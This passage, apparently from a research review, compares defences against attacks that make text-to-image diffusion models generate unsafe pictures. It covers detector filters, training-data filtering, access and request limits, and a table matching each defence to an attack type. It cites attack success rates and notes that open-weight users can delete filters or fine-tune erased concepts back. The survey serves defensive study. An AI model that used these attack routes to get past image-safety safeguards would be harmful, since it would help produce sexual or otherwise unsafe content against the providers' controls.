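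Zhang and colleagues also tested DiSCO against APT, an attack that uses a language model to add harmful words to a prompt. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, APT raised the success rate for I2P's sexual prompts from 24.5% to 38.5%, and DiSCO then lowered it to 12.9%. But APT was not designed to evade DiSCO, and an attacker who knew about the defence would probably look for pictures that its detector misses, or for prompts whose effect survives the words DiSCO adds.

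### Filtering the training data

Removing unsafe pictures from the training data is the only defence here that tries to stop the model from learning the concept. It also lasts longer than erasure once the weights are public, because users can replace an erased model with the original. If the developer never trained an unfiltered model, users have no such replacement.

Models trained on filtered data can still be made to produce unsafe images. On the DiSCO team's four sets of attack prompts, the average success rate was 67.1% for Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 42.7% for version 2.0, whose training data Stability AI had filtered. The gap was wide for one set (77% against 21%) but narrow for Ring-A-Bell (90% against 86%). Some of the difference probably comes from version 2.0's new text encoder rather than the filtering. Qi and colleagues found a 92% success rate for Ring-A-Bell on version 2.1.

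A training-data filter misses some unsafe pictures, and a model may also combine elements of permitted pictures into a forbidden one. Filtering has to happen before training, so correcting a mistake means retraining the model, which is expensive. Users of an open model can also add the missing concept by fine-tuning it on a small collection of pictures.

### Limiting access

A closed service can prevent some adversarial searches by accepting only text and uploaded pictures, so that customers cannot enter learned word vectors or optimised noise. Ordinary users are unlikely to miss these inputs. Removing the choice of seed is slightly more inconvenient, because some people reuse a seed to reproduce a picture, and it doesn't stop anyone from resubmitting a prompt.

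Request limits slow down the searches that remain. The RISE attack used 4,000 requests, which would take less than three and a half hours at three seconds per picture, but 40 days under a cap of 100 pictures a day. The cap would also annoy professional users, and an attacker could spread the requests over several accounts. Monitoring for series of similar blocked prompts is more selective, but it requires the service to keep and examine its customers' prompts.

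Request limits and separate filters don't work once people can download the weights. Request limits need a server between the user and the model, and a downloaded model doesn't have one. SafeGuider, CSTI and DiSCO are separate programs, so the user can delete them like any other filter. Only changes to the weights remain part of the downloaded model, and users can try to reverse those.

### Which defence answers which search

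The right defence depends on which input the attacker can change and who runs the model.

| Search | Closed service | Open weights |
|---|---|---|
| Optimised or fluent prompts | Filters on prompts and pictures, request limits, adversarially trained erasure | Adversarially trained erasure, until the user restores the original parts or fine-tunes |
| Learned word vectors | Accept only text | STEREO resists best in the tests so far, but draws unrelated objects worse |
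| Same prompt, many seeds | Image filter, erasure trained on difficult noise | Erasure trained on difficult noise |
| Noise optimised with gradients | Give no control over the noise | Erasure trained on optimised noise, which researchers have tested only on one-step models |
| Noise inverted from a picture | Give no control over the noise | No reliable defence yet, though the attacker already has the picture |

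Few defences cover more than one row of the last column. RECELER with the noise search comes closest, because RECELER already trains against adversarial prompts. It had by far the fewest nudity failures in Komaei Koma and colleagues' experiments, but it was the worst at preserving other styles and objects. The researchers did not test it against prompt attacks, so it is not yet known whether one model can resist both kinds of search without losing more of its ordinary abilities.
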